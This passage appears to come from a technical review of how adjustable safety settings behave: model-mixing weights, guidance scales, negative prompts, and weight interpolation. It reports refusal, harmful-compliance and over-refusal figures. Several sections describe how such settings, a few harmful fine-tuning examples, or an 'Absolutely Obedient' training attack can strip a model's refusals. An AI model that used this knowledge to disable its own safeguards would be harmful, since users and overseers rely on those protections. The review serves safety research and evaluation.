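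| Model | Refusals, alone | Refusals, with anchor | Harmful replies, alone | Harmful replies, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 16.9% | 90.8% | 48.3% | 3.3% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 34.5% | 88.5% | 46.6% | 3.5% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 28.1% | 91.1% | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.5% | 76.4% | 54.3% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.6% | 92.1% | 8.0% | 2.9% |

Phrase-matching shows a larger improvement than the judge for all five models, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as the conservative measure. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose by 74 points, while its harmful replies fell by 45. The two measures differ because base models often answer with incoherent or repetitive text, which is neither a refusal nor useful for causing harm. The harmful-reply columns are therefore the better guide, and they still show a large improvement.

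Qwen3-8B-Base refused 85% of the requests on its own, although it is a base model. Setting λ to 0 would be far less dangerous with a reference model like this than with Llama-3.1-8B, so the risk of allowing the full range of λ depends heavily on the reference model.

Most of the protection comes from mixing the first few tokens. Llama-3.1-8B alone refused 17.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Choosing between three openings with no averaged steps raised this to 30.4%, and three averaged steps raised it to 92.7%. Averaging for more than six steps added only about four points on the combined set of requests.

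Protecting only the opening does not always prevent harmful answers. With a six-token opening, DeepSeek-Math would begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the protected opening to 20 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose only from 13% to 20% on WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in longer and more elaborate prompts.

They also varied α for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the closest any of these papers comes to plotting refusals against a mixing weight. Refusals stopped rising by α = 0.5, where they reached 94.4% on AdvBench. Averaging should produce this plateau. If the anchor gives one opening token nearly all the probability and the other model's probabilities are more spread out, giving the anchor half the weight is enough to make that token the most likely, and more weight doesn't change which token ranks first.

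The lower end of this curve is hard to interpret because even α = 0 does not show the unprotected model's own behaviour. The software still considers only tokens among the anchor's top 50, and the judge still chooses between three replies. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its unaligned counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B still refused between 25% and 52% of requests, depending on the test set. A large part of the effect therefore comes from the search rather than the anchor's alignment.

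Protection also increased over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 11% to 22% on a hard set of harmless requests from OR-Bench, and from 6% to 40% on XSTest, another test built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. Over-refusal on the OR-Bench set stayed near 20% whatever the value of α. This makes α a poor control for trading safety against over-refusal, although Chawla and colleagues present it as one. Calibrating the anchor better would probably help more than adjusting α.

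Mathematics and medical scores fell by only 0.4 points, but that result comes from a mode that uses less computation, with a single opening and no judge. The full ALIGNBEAM method takes about five times as long as running the model alone. A much simpler method, which forces the reply to start with a fixed opening, did about as well. It refused 97.7% of AdvBench prompts and had a 23.7% over-refusal rate on the OR-Bench set, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% for ALIGNBEAM.

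The conference abstract of *ALIGNBEAM* calls the trade-offs between safety, speed and usefulness "user-tunable parameters". A user who could tune them could also set the length of the mixed opening to zero, which would remove most of the protection with Llama-3.1-8B.

### When the guiding model is unreliable

Adding an aligned model does not always improve the result. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, studied an existing method called NUDGING, in which a base model writes the reply and a small aligned model steps in only when the base model is unsure, meaning that its most likely next token has a probability below 40%. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six sets of questions. Most of the aligned models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the base models they guided had 8 or 9 billion.

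Results depended heavily on the choice of guide. On XSTest, Gemma-2-9b scored 0.90 with a small Llama model as its guide and 0.47 with a small Qwen model. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% alone, 27% with Qwen's guidance and 59% with Gemma's. Qwen models guided by other Qwen models did worse than with no guide on every set of questions. The guide's vocabulary did not explain these differences, since some pairs with heavily overlapping token choices did badly and some with little overlap did well.

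On three of the six sets, including XSTest, pairs in which the guide intervened more often also scored significantly worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide does poorly at the same difficult points as the base model. A bad suggestion there makes the following text harder to continue, which triggers more interventions. Limiting interventions to 15% of tokens lowered the mathematics score of all four pairs they tried, so frequent intervention is probably a result of poor guidance rather than its cause. They recommend measuring the intervention rate on a small sample and treating a rate above about 20% as an early warning.

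Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at each uncertain point. It gives the guide more weight when the guide is confident and when its suggestion is already plausible under the base model. They claim improvements of up to 50%. That figure comes from Llama guiding Gemma on 100 XSTest prompts, where the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15, a difference of five prompts. On the full test, the same pair scored 0.90 with either method. The gap between 0.10 and 0.90 suggests that the scores in the two tables measure different things, but the paper does not explain this. For the other pairs, gains on the full tests were at most 0.02 and within the margin of error.

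The scores are also hard to interpret as safety results. Gan and colleagues describe XSTest as a set of adversarial safety prompts, but its purpose is to detect over-refusal. They also report only overall accuracy, which may not reveal a change in harmful compliance.

A small sweep tested fixed guide weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with Qwen guiding Llama. As the weight increased, the XSTest score rose from 0.45 to 0.52 and then 0.54, while the mathematics score rose from 0.23 to 0.28 and then fell to 0.12. This looks like the familiar trade-off between alignment and ability, but the figures need caution because the pair's mathematics score with the automatic weight is 0.12 in the table for this sweep and 0.29 in the main results for the full test.

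## Do guidance scales change safety in the same way?

Classifier-free guidance uses only one model and runs it with and without a condition such as a system prompt. Raising the guidance scale, γ, makes the output follow the prompt more closely. The effect on safety depends on the prompt's instructions.

### The same formula with a different contrast

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the method from image generators to language models. Their rule for each next token is

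guided logits = logits without the prompt + γ·(logits with the prompt − logits without it)

When the guidance scale γ is 0, the prompt has no effect. At γ = 1 the model runs normally, and values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. The rule has the same mathematical form as mixing the logits of two models.

The name comes from an older technique, in which a separate classifier scored how well an unfinished image matched its description. By Bayes' rule, P(text | prompt) / P(text) is proportional to P(prompt | text), so the ratio of the model's two predictions can replace the classifier.

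In guidance, both predictions come from the same trained model. Setting λ to 0 removes the effect of preference training, but setting γ to 0 only removes the prompt, and the refusals that the model learned in training remain. Suppose an aligned model refuses a certain request 88% of the time without a system prompt, which is a log-odds of +2. A safety instruction raises the log-odds by 1, and an instruction to answer everything lowers them by 2. These made-up numbers give the following chances of refusal:

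| γ | With the safety instruction | With the permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 2% |

Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance and instruction training have different effects, though they had expected them to be similar. They compared a guided Falcon-7b base model with Falcon-7b-Instruct on about 33,000 examples. Both models concentrated their probability on fewer tokens than the unguided base model did, but largely on different tokens. Raising γ on a base model is therefore a poor substitute for aligning it.

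### Following the system prompt more closely

Sanchez and colleagues also tested guidance on a chatbot, GPT4All-J. They combined 25 system prompts, such as an instruction to write a sad response, with 46 user requests. Guidance contrasted each system prompt with the chatbot's default one, and γ ranged from 1 to 6. Volunteers compared guided and unguided replies without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, the best setting, they chose the guided reply as better at following the system prompt 75% of the time. Guidance at this setting did not harm relevance to the user's request, with 52% preferring the guided reply, but relevance declined from γ = 4. The 611 votes were spread over six settings, so the exact value of γ that works best is uncertain.

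The best γ also depends on the task. With CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 11.0% to 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and fell to 8.6% at γ = 2.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests closer to safety, which measured how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept to its system prompt under guidance. The contrasting prompt left out the whole system prompt, except in one test, where it left out only the rules. The last column shows the same model without guidance, after further training to follow system prompts.

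| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Further training, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on task despite examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| Obeying format and length limits | 66.6% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 84.0% |
| Handling an access code correctly under attack | 55.4% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Keeping to realistic guardrails | 51.9% | 54.4% | 55.6% | 66.5% |
| Keeping rules that users try to break | 62.3% | 61.8–63.5% | 60.7–63.3% | 85.3% |

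Guidance clearly helped the model stay on task and obey format limits, but it did little when users tried to break the rules, the case that matters most for safety. Further training raised the model's score in that case by 23 points, and adding guidance to the retrained model changed its scores by less than three points on every test. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies whatever mechanism a model already has for prioritizing the system prompt.

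Like a high λ, a high γ can favour tokens that are very unlikely under normal prompting. To prevent this, Mu and colleagues excluded any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, and this plausibility threshold brought modest gains.

Such a threshold would also limit how far γ can shift refusals. If a normally prompted model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and an answer 5% of the time, the answer falls below the cutoff and stays excluded at every value of γ. But the cutoff depends on the model's probabilities with the system prompt in place, so someone who can rewrite that prompt can change which openings pass.

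### Refusals under guidance

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring refusals. They told five open models to act as specialists, such as medical assistants, and to refuse questions outside their field. They contrasted this with a default prompt like "You are a helpful assistant". Each cell below gives the refusal rate at γ = 1, then at γ = 3.

| Model | Permitted questions | Off-topic questions | Off-topic questions written to evade the restriction |
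|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% → 56% | 18% → 81% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47% → 75% | 66% → 86% | 35% → 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 11% → 25% | 33% → 59% | 45% → 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 10% → 27% | 52% → 79% | 18% → 43% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 20% → 39% | 50% → 77% | 14% → 30% |

In Dong and colleagues' results, acceptance of permitted questions fell in all five models, although they write that it stays stable or even rises. At γ = 3, Llama refused more than half the questions it was supposed to answer, while still answering most of the evasive questions. These figures show that amplifying an instruction to refuse can cause heavy over-refusal. They do not measure harmful compliance, because off-topic questions are mostly harmless.

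In another experiment, Dong and colleagues found that guidance can override behavior learned in training. They prompted Qwen-2.5-14B to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student would. It still got 91% right with ordinary prompting, but only 11% at γ = 3. Some of this drop was general damage, since its score when playing a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, but most of it came from the model playing the weak student. Refusing harmful requests is also learned in training, so guidance toward a prompt describing a character who never refuses might weaken it in the same way, though they did not test this.

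Guidance may have less to amplify when a prompt gives safety instructions than when it assigns a persona. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activations of 17 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without system prompts. Across the 14 smaller models, persona prompts substantially changed activations in 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts did so in 7% of layers, hardly more than the 5% for near-empty prompts. An instruction lifting all restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers as the safety instructions.

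This is weak evidence about guided refusals, though. Usama and Chang used 100 general questions about facts, reasoning and writing, and a safety instruction should have little effect on the answers to those. They also measured activations, whereas guidance multiplies a difference in logits. A small change in activations could still matter if it affects the first word of a reply.

### Image generators

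Users of image generators have had a guidance scale for years. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Guidance applies the same formula to the model's noise predictions. A higher scale makes the image match the prompt more closely, including when the prompt describes something harmful.

In *SafeCFG*, Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024) measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator. They gave it harmful prompts at seven scales and used automatic detectors to count nude and violent images. They also measured the quality of harmless images with FID, a statistical distance from real images (lower is better). The table compares ordinary guidance with SafeCFG, the paper's safer version, at five of those scales. The paper's scale starts at 0 for normal prompting, so the table adds 1 to each scale value to match γ.

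| γ | Nudity, ordinary | Nudity, SafeCFG | Violence, ordinary | Violence, SafeCFG | FID, ordinary | FID, SafeCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 39% | 39% | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 11% | 43% | 31% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 53% | 6% | 44% | 24% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 8.5 | 61% | 4% | 45% | 14% | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 4% | 45% | 12% | 15.5 | 15.7 |

Under ordinary guidance, nudity rose steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 4 and then levelled off, while violence barely changed. The effect of a guidance setting on safety can therefore depend heavily on the type of content. The low nudity rate at γ = 1 offers little safety benefit, because image quality at that setting was very poor.

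### Steering away from unsafe images

Many image generators also accept a negative prompt, a description of what to leave out. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, explain why people need one. Asked for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a mustache, Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw a mustache, because its text encoder handles negation badly. Putting "a mustache" in the negative prompt works better. For safety, an operator can put nudity or violence there and subtract its influence:

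guided = plain + a·(wanted − plain) − b·(unsafe − plain)

Each term is a noise prediction. The "plain" term is the prediction made without a prompt, and b sets the strength of the negative push. Safe Latent Diffusion, an established method of this type, has four preset strengths. When Pan and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weakest preset cut nudity from 61% to 23%, and the strongest cut it to 6%. The FID of harmless images worsened from 14.2 with no protection to 15.9 at the weakest preset and 21.0 at the strongest.

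Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, found a similar trade-off with a fixed negative prompt and the same image generator. On P4D, a set of prompts designed to defeat safety measures, the attack success rate fell from 96% without a negative prompt to 30% at a negative scale of 7.5, 5% at 15 and zero at 20. Over those three scales, a score for how well harmless images matched their prompts fell from 0.313 to 0.277.

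A constant negative push degrades harmless images because it acts on every image. Koulischer and colleagues show that the push can be strong even when the image is far from the forbidden concept. They instead multiply the push by p/(1−p), where p is the estimated probability that the emerging image contains that concept. At p = 0.01 the push almost vanishes, while at p = 0.9 it is nine times the base strength. In one example, the prompt was an English breakfast and the negative prompt was a view of a skyline. The constant push unnecessarily altered a teacup, while the adaptive version did not change the image. They tried only five such prompts, and their larger tests used simple datasets of digits and small photographs.

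Chang and colleagues use a second model that checks the unfinished image ten times and identifies what to remove. At a negative scale of 20, 11% of P4D attacks succeeded, and harmless images matched their prompts almost as well as with no protection. But the fixed prompt blocked more attacks at that scale, and the checks raised the time per image from 12 to 30 seconds. *SP-Guard* (2025) adjusts the guidance strength to each prompt's estimated risk and applies the guidance only to the risky parts of the image.

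SafeCFG builds the adjustment into guidance itself. Pan and colleagues replace the empty prompt in the contrast with a version of the user's prompt processed by a small trained network. For a harmless prompt, the network learns to imitate the empty prompt, so guidance works normally. For a harmful one, it learns to produce the prediction 2·harmful − empty. The contrast then becomes

harmful − (2·harmful − empty) = −(harmful − empty)

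The sign of the guidance is flipped, so a higher scale pushes the image away from the harmful request. The values in the table's SafeCFG columns therefore fall as γ rises, while FID barely worsens. The result may not hold as well for unfamiliar requests, because Pan and colleagues took their harmful prompts for training and testing from the same collection.

Guidance is also harder to apply in fast image generators, which finish an image in one to eight steps. According to *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), the predictions for the wanted and unwanted prompts differ so much after one large step that multiplying their difference ruins the image. The paper's method instead applies the formula to attention features inside the model, caps the size of the result and blends it with the original features. With Flux-Schnell, a four-step model, this improved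 FID from 25.5 to 24.5. Images matched their prompts more closely as the scale rose, but overall quality peaked at scales of about 4 to 8.

Those figures come from the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they do not measure how well the method suppresses unsafe content. Chen and colleagues do show that negative prompts can work again in models where they had stopped working. They warn that more precise control could also help people make deepfakes.

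Negative guidance also relies on how the model represents the unsafe concept. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that such guidance fails in models trained to forget unsafe concepts, probably because they no longer predict clearly what to avoid. Combining unlearning with negative guidance can therefore work less well than expected.

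### What carries over to text

Language models can use negative prompts too. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes ROSE, which prompts a model to behave badly and then penalises the tokens that this prompt favours. *PromptCD* (2026) pairs a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. Swapping the two prompts would reverse the effect. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* describes Self-CD, which compares a model's predictions with and without a safety prompt and uses the difference to remove excessive caution. The same contrast can therefore increase or reduce refusals.

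The loss of quality also occurs with guidance. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested other forms of safety guidance on LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion. Without guidance, 38.6% of its continuations of harmful prompts were unsafe. One method reduced this to 29.4%, and a stronger one to 22.4%. But the stronger method's text was far less natural, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model) of 225 against 42. Its perplexity on harmless prompts was only 21.6, so a tester who checked quality only on those prompts would have missed the damage.

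The steep rise in nudity doesn't predict well how guidance would affect chatbots. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not refuse prompts as an aligned language model does, so guidance had little to overcome. In an aligned model, a permissive prompt has to overcome refusals present in both predictions. The weak-student experiment suggests that guidance can overcome this kind of training, but Sanchez and colleagues warned in 2023 that they had not tested guidance with prompts meant to override alignment. The later experiments on system prompts did not measure harmful compliance either.

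Who writes the prompts matters as much as who sets γ. If a provider writes both prompts and the first contains a safety instruction, a user who controls γ can turn that instruction off by setting γ to 0, or reverse it with a negative value. Requiring γ to be at least 1 prevents both. This minimum doesn't provide the same protection when a deployer or user writes the system prompt, because a γ above 1 then amplifies whatever that person has asked for.

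## Is the loss of safety gradual or sudden when model weights are interpolated?

The best-known evidence of a sudden loss of safety comes from experiments that change a model's weights at random, which a strength setting never does. Much less evidence exists on interpolating between a reference model and its aligned version. In the most direct test, on Llama-2, safety stayed level near the chat model, but a flaw in how the test counted refusals makes it unclear what happens closer to the base model.

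### One blended model instead of two

Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. If the reference model and the aligned model have the same architecture, someone can blend them number by number:

weights(λ) = reference weights + λ·(aligned weights − reference weights)

As with mixed outputs, a setting of 0 gives the reference model and 1 gives the aligned model. But the software blends the weights only once, before generating any text, and then runs a single model, which takes the usual amount of time and memory. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) compares this with a method that adds the difference between two models' logits to those of a third, and so needs three passes per token instead of one.

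However, λ is harder to change with blended weights, because each new value means recalculating the model, while mixing outputs lets λ vary from one token to the next. A provider that offered ten settings would have to keep ten blended models ready, or store the difference in weights separately and add it on demand.

Blending weights also produces a different model from mixing outputs. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's results by its own weights, so the output does not change in proportion to the weights. In an invented example, the log-odds of refusing a request are a·b − 4, where a and b are weights in successive layers. Both weights are 1 in the reference model and 3 in the aligned model, so the log-odds are −3 and +5. At λ = 0.5, mixing outputs gives log-odds of +1 and a 73% chance of refusal. Blending weights makes a and b both 2, which gives log-odds of 0 and a 50% chance.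 The proof that λ imitates a different training penalty therefore does not cover blended weights. The two methods agree closely only when the models are so similar that the output changes almost in proportion to the weights.

Liu and colleagues also tried blending weights in their Zephyr-7b experiment. It worked, but the answers scored lower on MT-Bench than those produced by blending outputs. They plot this penalty as a curve but do not give a number.

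Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis got better results from blending weights than from combining logits. For each of five style attributes, they trained two copies of Llama-2-7B at opposite extremes, such as formal and informal writing. They then compared blends of each pair with models trained on both kinds of text in matching proportions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the blends differed from these custom-trained models by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.11 for the method that combines three sets of logits. This doesn't really contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured the quality of answers rather than the match in style. Neither experiment shows which method preserves more refusals.

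Style changed smoothly as the weights were interpolated. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost in a straight line, while sentiment and humour levelled off near the extremes. The scores stayed predictable when the interpolation setting went outside its normal range, to about −1 and 2, but beyond that the text quickly got worse. Refusal is closer to an either-or choice than politeness is, so these curves are only weak evidence that refusals would change smoothly too.

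Models also differ in how far they can be blended before they lose ability. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) blends each model with a version of it trained to resist attacks on its safety. It then looks for the largest share of the trained version, up to 0.5, that lowers the model's score on a common-sense test by no more than five percentage points. That share was the full 0.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

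### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how safety changes as a model's weights move away from their released values. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 as follows:

1. They drew a random direction, meaning a random change to every weight.
2. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's own weights. A perturbation of 0.1 is then a tenth as large as the weights themselves.
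3. They added the change in 20 steps of increasing size, both forwards and backwards.
4. At each step the model answered the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as harmful compliance.

All four models kept refusing harmful requests as long as the change to their weights was small. Beyond a certain distance, they lost their safety almost at once, in a drop "as steep as a step function". Peng and colleagues named the safe region a safety basin. Its width and depth varied between models, and it was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion one.

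The loss of safety was sudden, in that the model switched from refusing to answering most of the 80 requests at nearly the same distance. But the tested distances were about 0.05 apart, so the change may be more gradual within that interval than it looks.

Ability declined more gradually than safety. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat multiple-choice questions on algebra, American history and foreign policy while changing its weights in one random direction. Scores changed without a sudden drop, and on foreign policy the model did slightly better at 0.15 along that direction than with its original weights.

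Published replies from Llama-2-7B-chat show that a model can lose its refusals and its problem-solving ability separately. With its original weights, the model refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses and correctly added up a start-up's spending over two years. At −0.25, it still got the sum right but began to write the virus tutorial. After an equal change in the opposite direction, to +0.25, it still refused to write the tutorial but failed to solve the sum. At −0.5 and +0.5, it produced only gibberish.

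The test counts gibberish as harmful compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, which exaggerates the danger far from the original weights. But the basin doesn't seem to result from this error. Llama-2-7B-chat still wrote fluently up to a distance of about 0.4, including at distances where it had stopped refusing. Peng and colleagues also found a similar basin when a judge model, Llama Guard 2, rated the replies, and when they used a different set of harmful requests.

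A score called VISAGE summarises the basin by averaging the safety margin (100 minus the harmful compliance rate) over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. It leaves out points where the model complies with every request, so it reflects how safe the model is inside the basin more than how wide the basin is. With the Llama-2 system prompt, Llama-3 scored 90.4 and Llama-2 scored 85.3. Vicuna scored 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another, perhaps because the random directions differed.

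Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning (further training on new examples). After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89%. Llama-2's lower rate fits VISAGE's prediction, but the gap is small and two models are too few to confirm it. Ten examples were enough to take either model out of its basin, which is more striking than the difference between them.

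The basin also depends on the prompt. Removing the system prompt cut the VISAGE score of the earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8. A provider that measured the basin under its own system prompt would learn little about a deployer's product that uses a different one. Even in the middle of its basin, a model can be unsafe if the requests are hostile enough. Four of six jailbreak prompts, which use special wording to get past refusals, worked on the unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat. Slight random changes to the weights made such prompts fail more often.

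### From the base model to the chat model

Changing the strength setting λ moves the weights along one line, while a random change moves them almost entirely at right angles to it. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/πn), where a cosine of 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.00001.

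The distances aren't comparable either, because Peng and colleagues scale random changes to the size of the weights, whereas λ is a multiple of the change that alignment training made. A basin that ends at a random perturbation of 0.2 does not imply that refusals fail at λ = 0.8.

Peng and colleagues tested blends of one pair of models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, by interpolating between their weights. They used the same 80 requests, once as plain text and once in the chat format, which includes Llama-2's system prompt. In both formats, the chat model complied much less often than the base model. In the chat format, blends near the chat model were as safe as the chat model itself. This surprised them, because the ease of breaking a model's safety by fine-tuning had suggested that any change to an aligned model's weights is dangerous.

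A level stretch near λ = 1 does not show whether safety falls gradually or suddenly at lower λ. The S-shaped curve that mixed outputs produce is also nearly flat there, and so is a curve with a sudden drop further down. The level stretch mainly means that a provider could lower λ slightly for this pair without seeing much effect on plain requests.

Results near the base model are harder to interpret because of how the test detects refusals. In the chat format, the base model often repeated its system prompt instead of replying to the request. Llama-2's system prompt tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and the detector counted the repeated text as a refusal. This made the base model's measured rate of harmful compliance too low. Blends with a low λ may have repeated the prompt too, so the loss of safety could appear at the wrong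 setting or look smaller than it was.

Peng and colleagues report this problem. The plain-text version avoids it but tests the chat model in a format that its alignment training did not use. A judge model that checked each reply for harmful content would have been a better test for this line, since it could distinguish a repeated prompt from a refusal.

In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues followed a similar line with a different measure. They call the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training an alignment vector, and present λ as a setting that users can adjust. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which already follows instructions, trained it to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, and then added the resulting vector in varying amounts.

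Each test question had a safe and an unsafe written reply. The model gave the safe reply a higher average log-probability per token for 53% of questions at λ = 0 and 93% at λ = 1, and the share rose steadily in between. Negative values of λ gave mixed results and never made the model consistently favour unsafe replies.

This curve is gradual and comes from a relevant kind of interpolation, but it measures how the model rated existing replies, not whether it refused requests. Those ratings could change steadily even if refusals disappeared suddenly.

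Other alignment vectors in *MEAV* adjust expertise. At λ = 0.5, a vector for expert medical answers made the model favour expert replies to 95% of medical questions. At λ = −1.2, the model favoured declining to answer 84% of them. It also favoured declining most financial and legal questions, even though the vector was for medical answers. Shahriar and colleagues warn that someone could use a harmful vector to undo a model's safety training, and that responsibility for an answer is harder to assign when users can adjust the model.

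### Some directions are riskier than others

If safety has a wide basin in random directions but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can break it, safety must depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the alignment direction, which runs from the unaligned weights of Llama-2-7B to the aligned ones, with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the model. Safety held over a wide range along the alignment direction but fell sharply after small movements in the harmful one. They call this shape a narrow safety basin.

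Lowering λ moves the model backwards along the alignment direction, so the wide safe range in that direction cannot extend back to an unsafe reference model. *AsFT* defines this range as much larger than the range in the harmful direction, but does not give it in values of λ. It therefore supports the idea that safety stays level near the chat model, but does not show how far λ can fall before safety declines.

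Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. They take this as a sign that harmful training works mainly by changing the weights in directions other than the alignment direction. But any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large, so the tiny cosine is weak evidence of a special relationship between these two.

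Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, make the same point about cosines and look only at the thousand weights that alignment training changed most within selected parts of the model. They studied harmless training examples that cause large weight changes because the model's usual reply differs greatly from the desired one. These examples moved Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B slightly back towards their pretrained weights in parts of the final layer, but not in the middle layers. Fine-tuning may therefore damage safety partly by moving a model back along the alignment line and partly by moving it off that line.

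*AsFT* proposes a method that fits the idea of a narrow basin. It penalises any part of a fine-tuning update that leaves the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The model gave unsafe replies to 17.6% of harmful instructions after ordinary training and to 4.0% after training with the penalty, with the same accuracy on the intended task. However, the penalty also limits how far the weights move in total, which might explain some of the benefit.

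The basin has also been found in newer models, again by changing the weights at random. Bach and colleagues averaged over 100 random directions and found VISAGE scores of 78.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on 3,000 of the strongly pulling examples reduced both scores to about 49 and visibly narrowed the basin. Because they chose the range of perturbations separately for each model, comparing scores before and after training is more informative than comparing Qwen with Llama.

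Even when weights are changed in random directions, how abruptly safety fails depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-2.5-7B had a VISAGE score of 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions. A method for restoring its safety raised the score to 56.1, and the restored model lost its safety more slowly as the random changes grew.

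### Past the aligned model

Weight extrapolation continues the same line beyond λ = 1. An existing method called ExPO does this to strengthen a model's alignment without more training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, asked whether it could also protect a model's safety against later fine-tuning. Their own method, LoX, extends only part of the difference between the two models:

LoX weights = aligned weights + α·(largest components of the alignment difference)

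They find the components with singular value decomposition, which splits the difference in each weight matrix into simple patterns and ranks them by size. They keep just enough components for the base model to match the aligned model's safety, which was six for their main model and three for the others. α is measured from the aligned model, so if it multiplied every component, as in ExPO, an α of 1.25 would equal a λ of 2.25.

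Perin and colleagues' main model was Llama-2-7B, which they aligned by DPO on 65,600 examples. They applied LoX with α = 1.25, fine-tuned the model and tested it on 100 harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 9% of the requests, compared with 63% without LoX. After training on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, the figures were 7% and 52%. The model with LoX was also slightly more helpful after the Dolly training, so broken text alone doesn't explain its low compliance rate.

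A map of safety around this model suggests why LoX helps. Perin and colleagues found that the aligned model sat in a narrow valley, where fine-tuning easily pushed it out of the safe region. Extrapolation moved it to a wider, flatter area, where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe.

More extrapolation did not always give more protection. One attack trains a model on ten examples to become an "Absolutely Obedient" agent. Without extrapolation, the main model complied with 84% of harmful requests after this attack. The table gives the rates with extrapolation, averaged over three runs.

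| α | Six largest components (LoX) | 100 largest components | All components (similar to ExPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 77% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 55% | 86% |
| 1 | 47% | 7% | 85% |
| 1.25 | 42% | 38% | not tested |

Extending every component helped at α = 0.5 but not at 0.75 or 1. Extending only six components made the model somewhat less robust at lower values of α and helped only from α = 1. The exact best setting is uncertain because the runs varied greatly, with the 42% for LoX averaging 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX increased compliance after the same attack from 69% to 81% for a Llama-2-7B aligned on only 22,500 examples.

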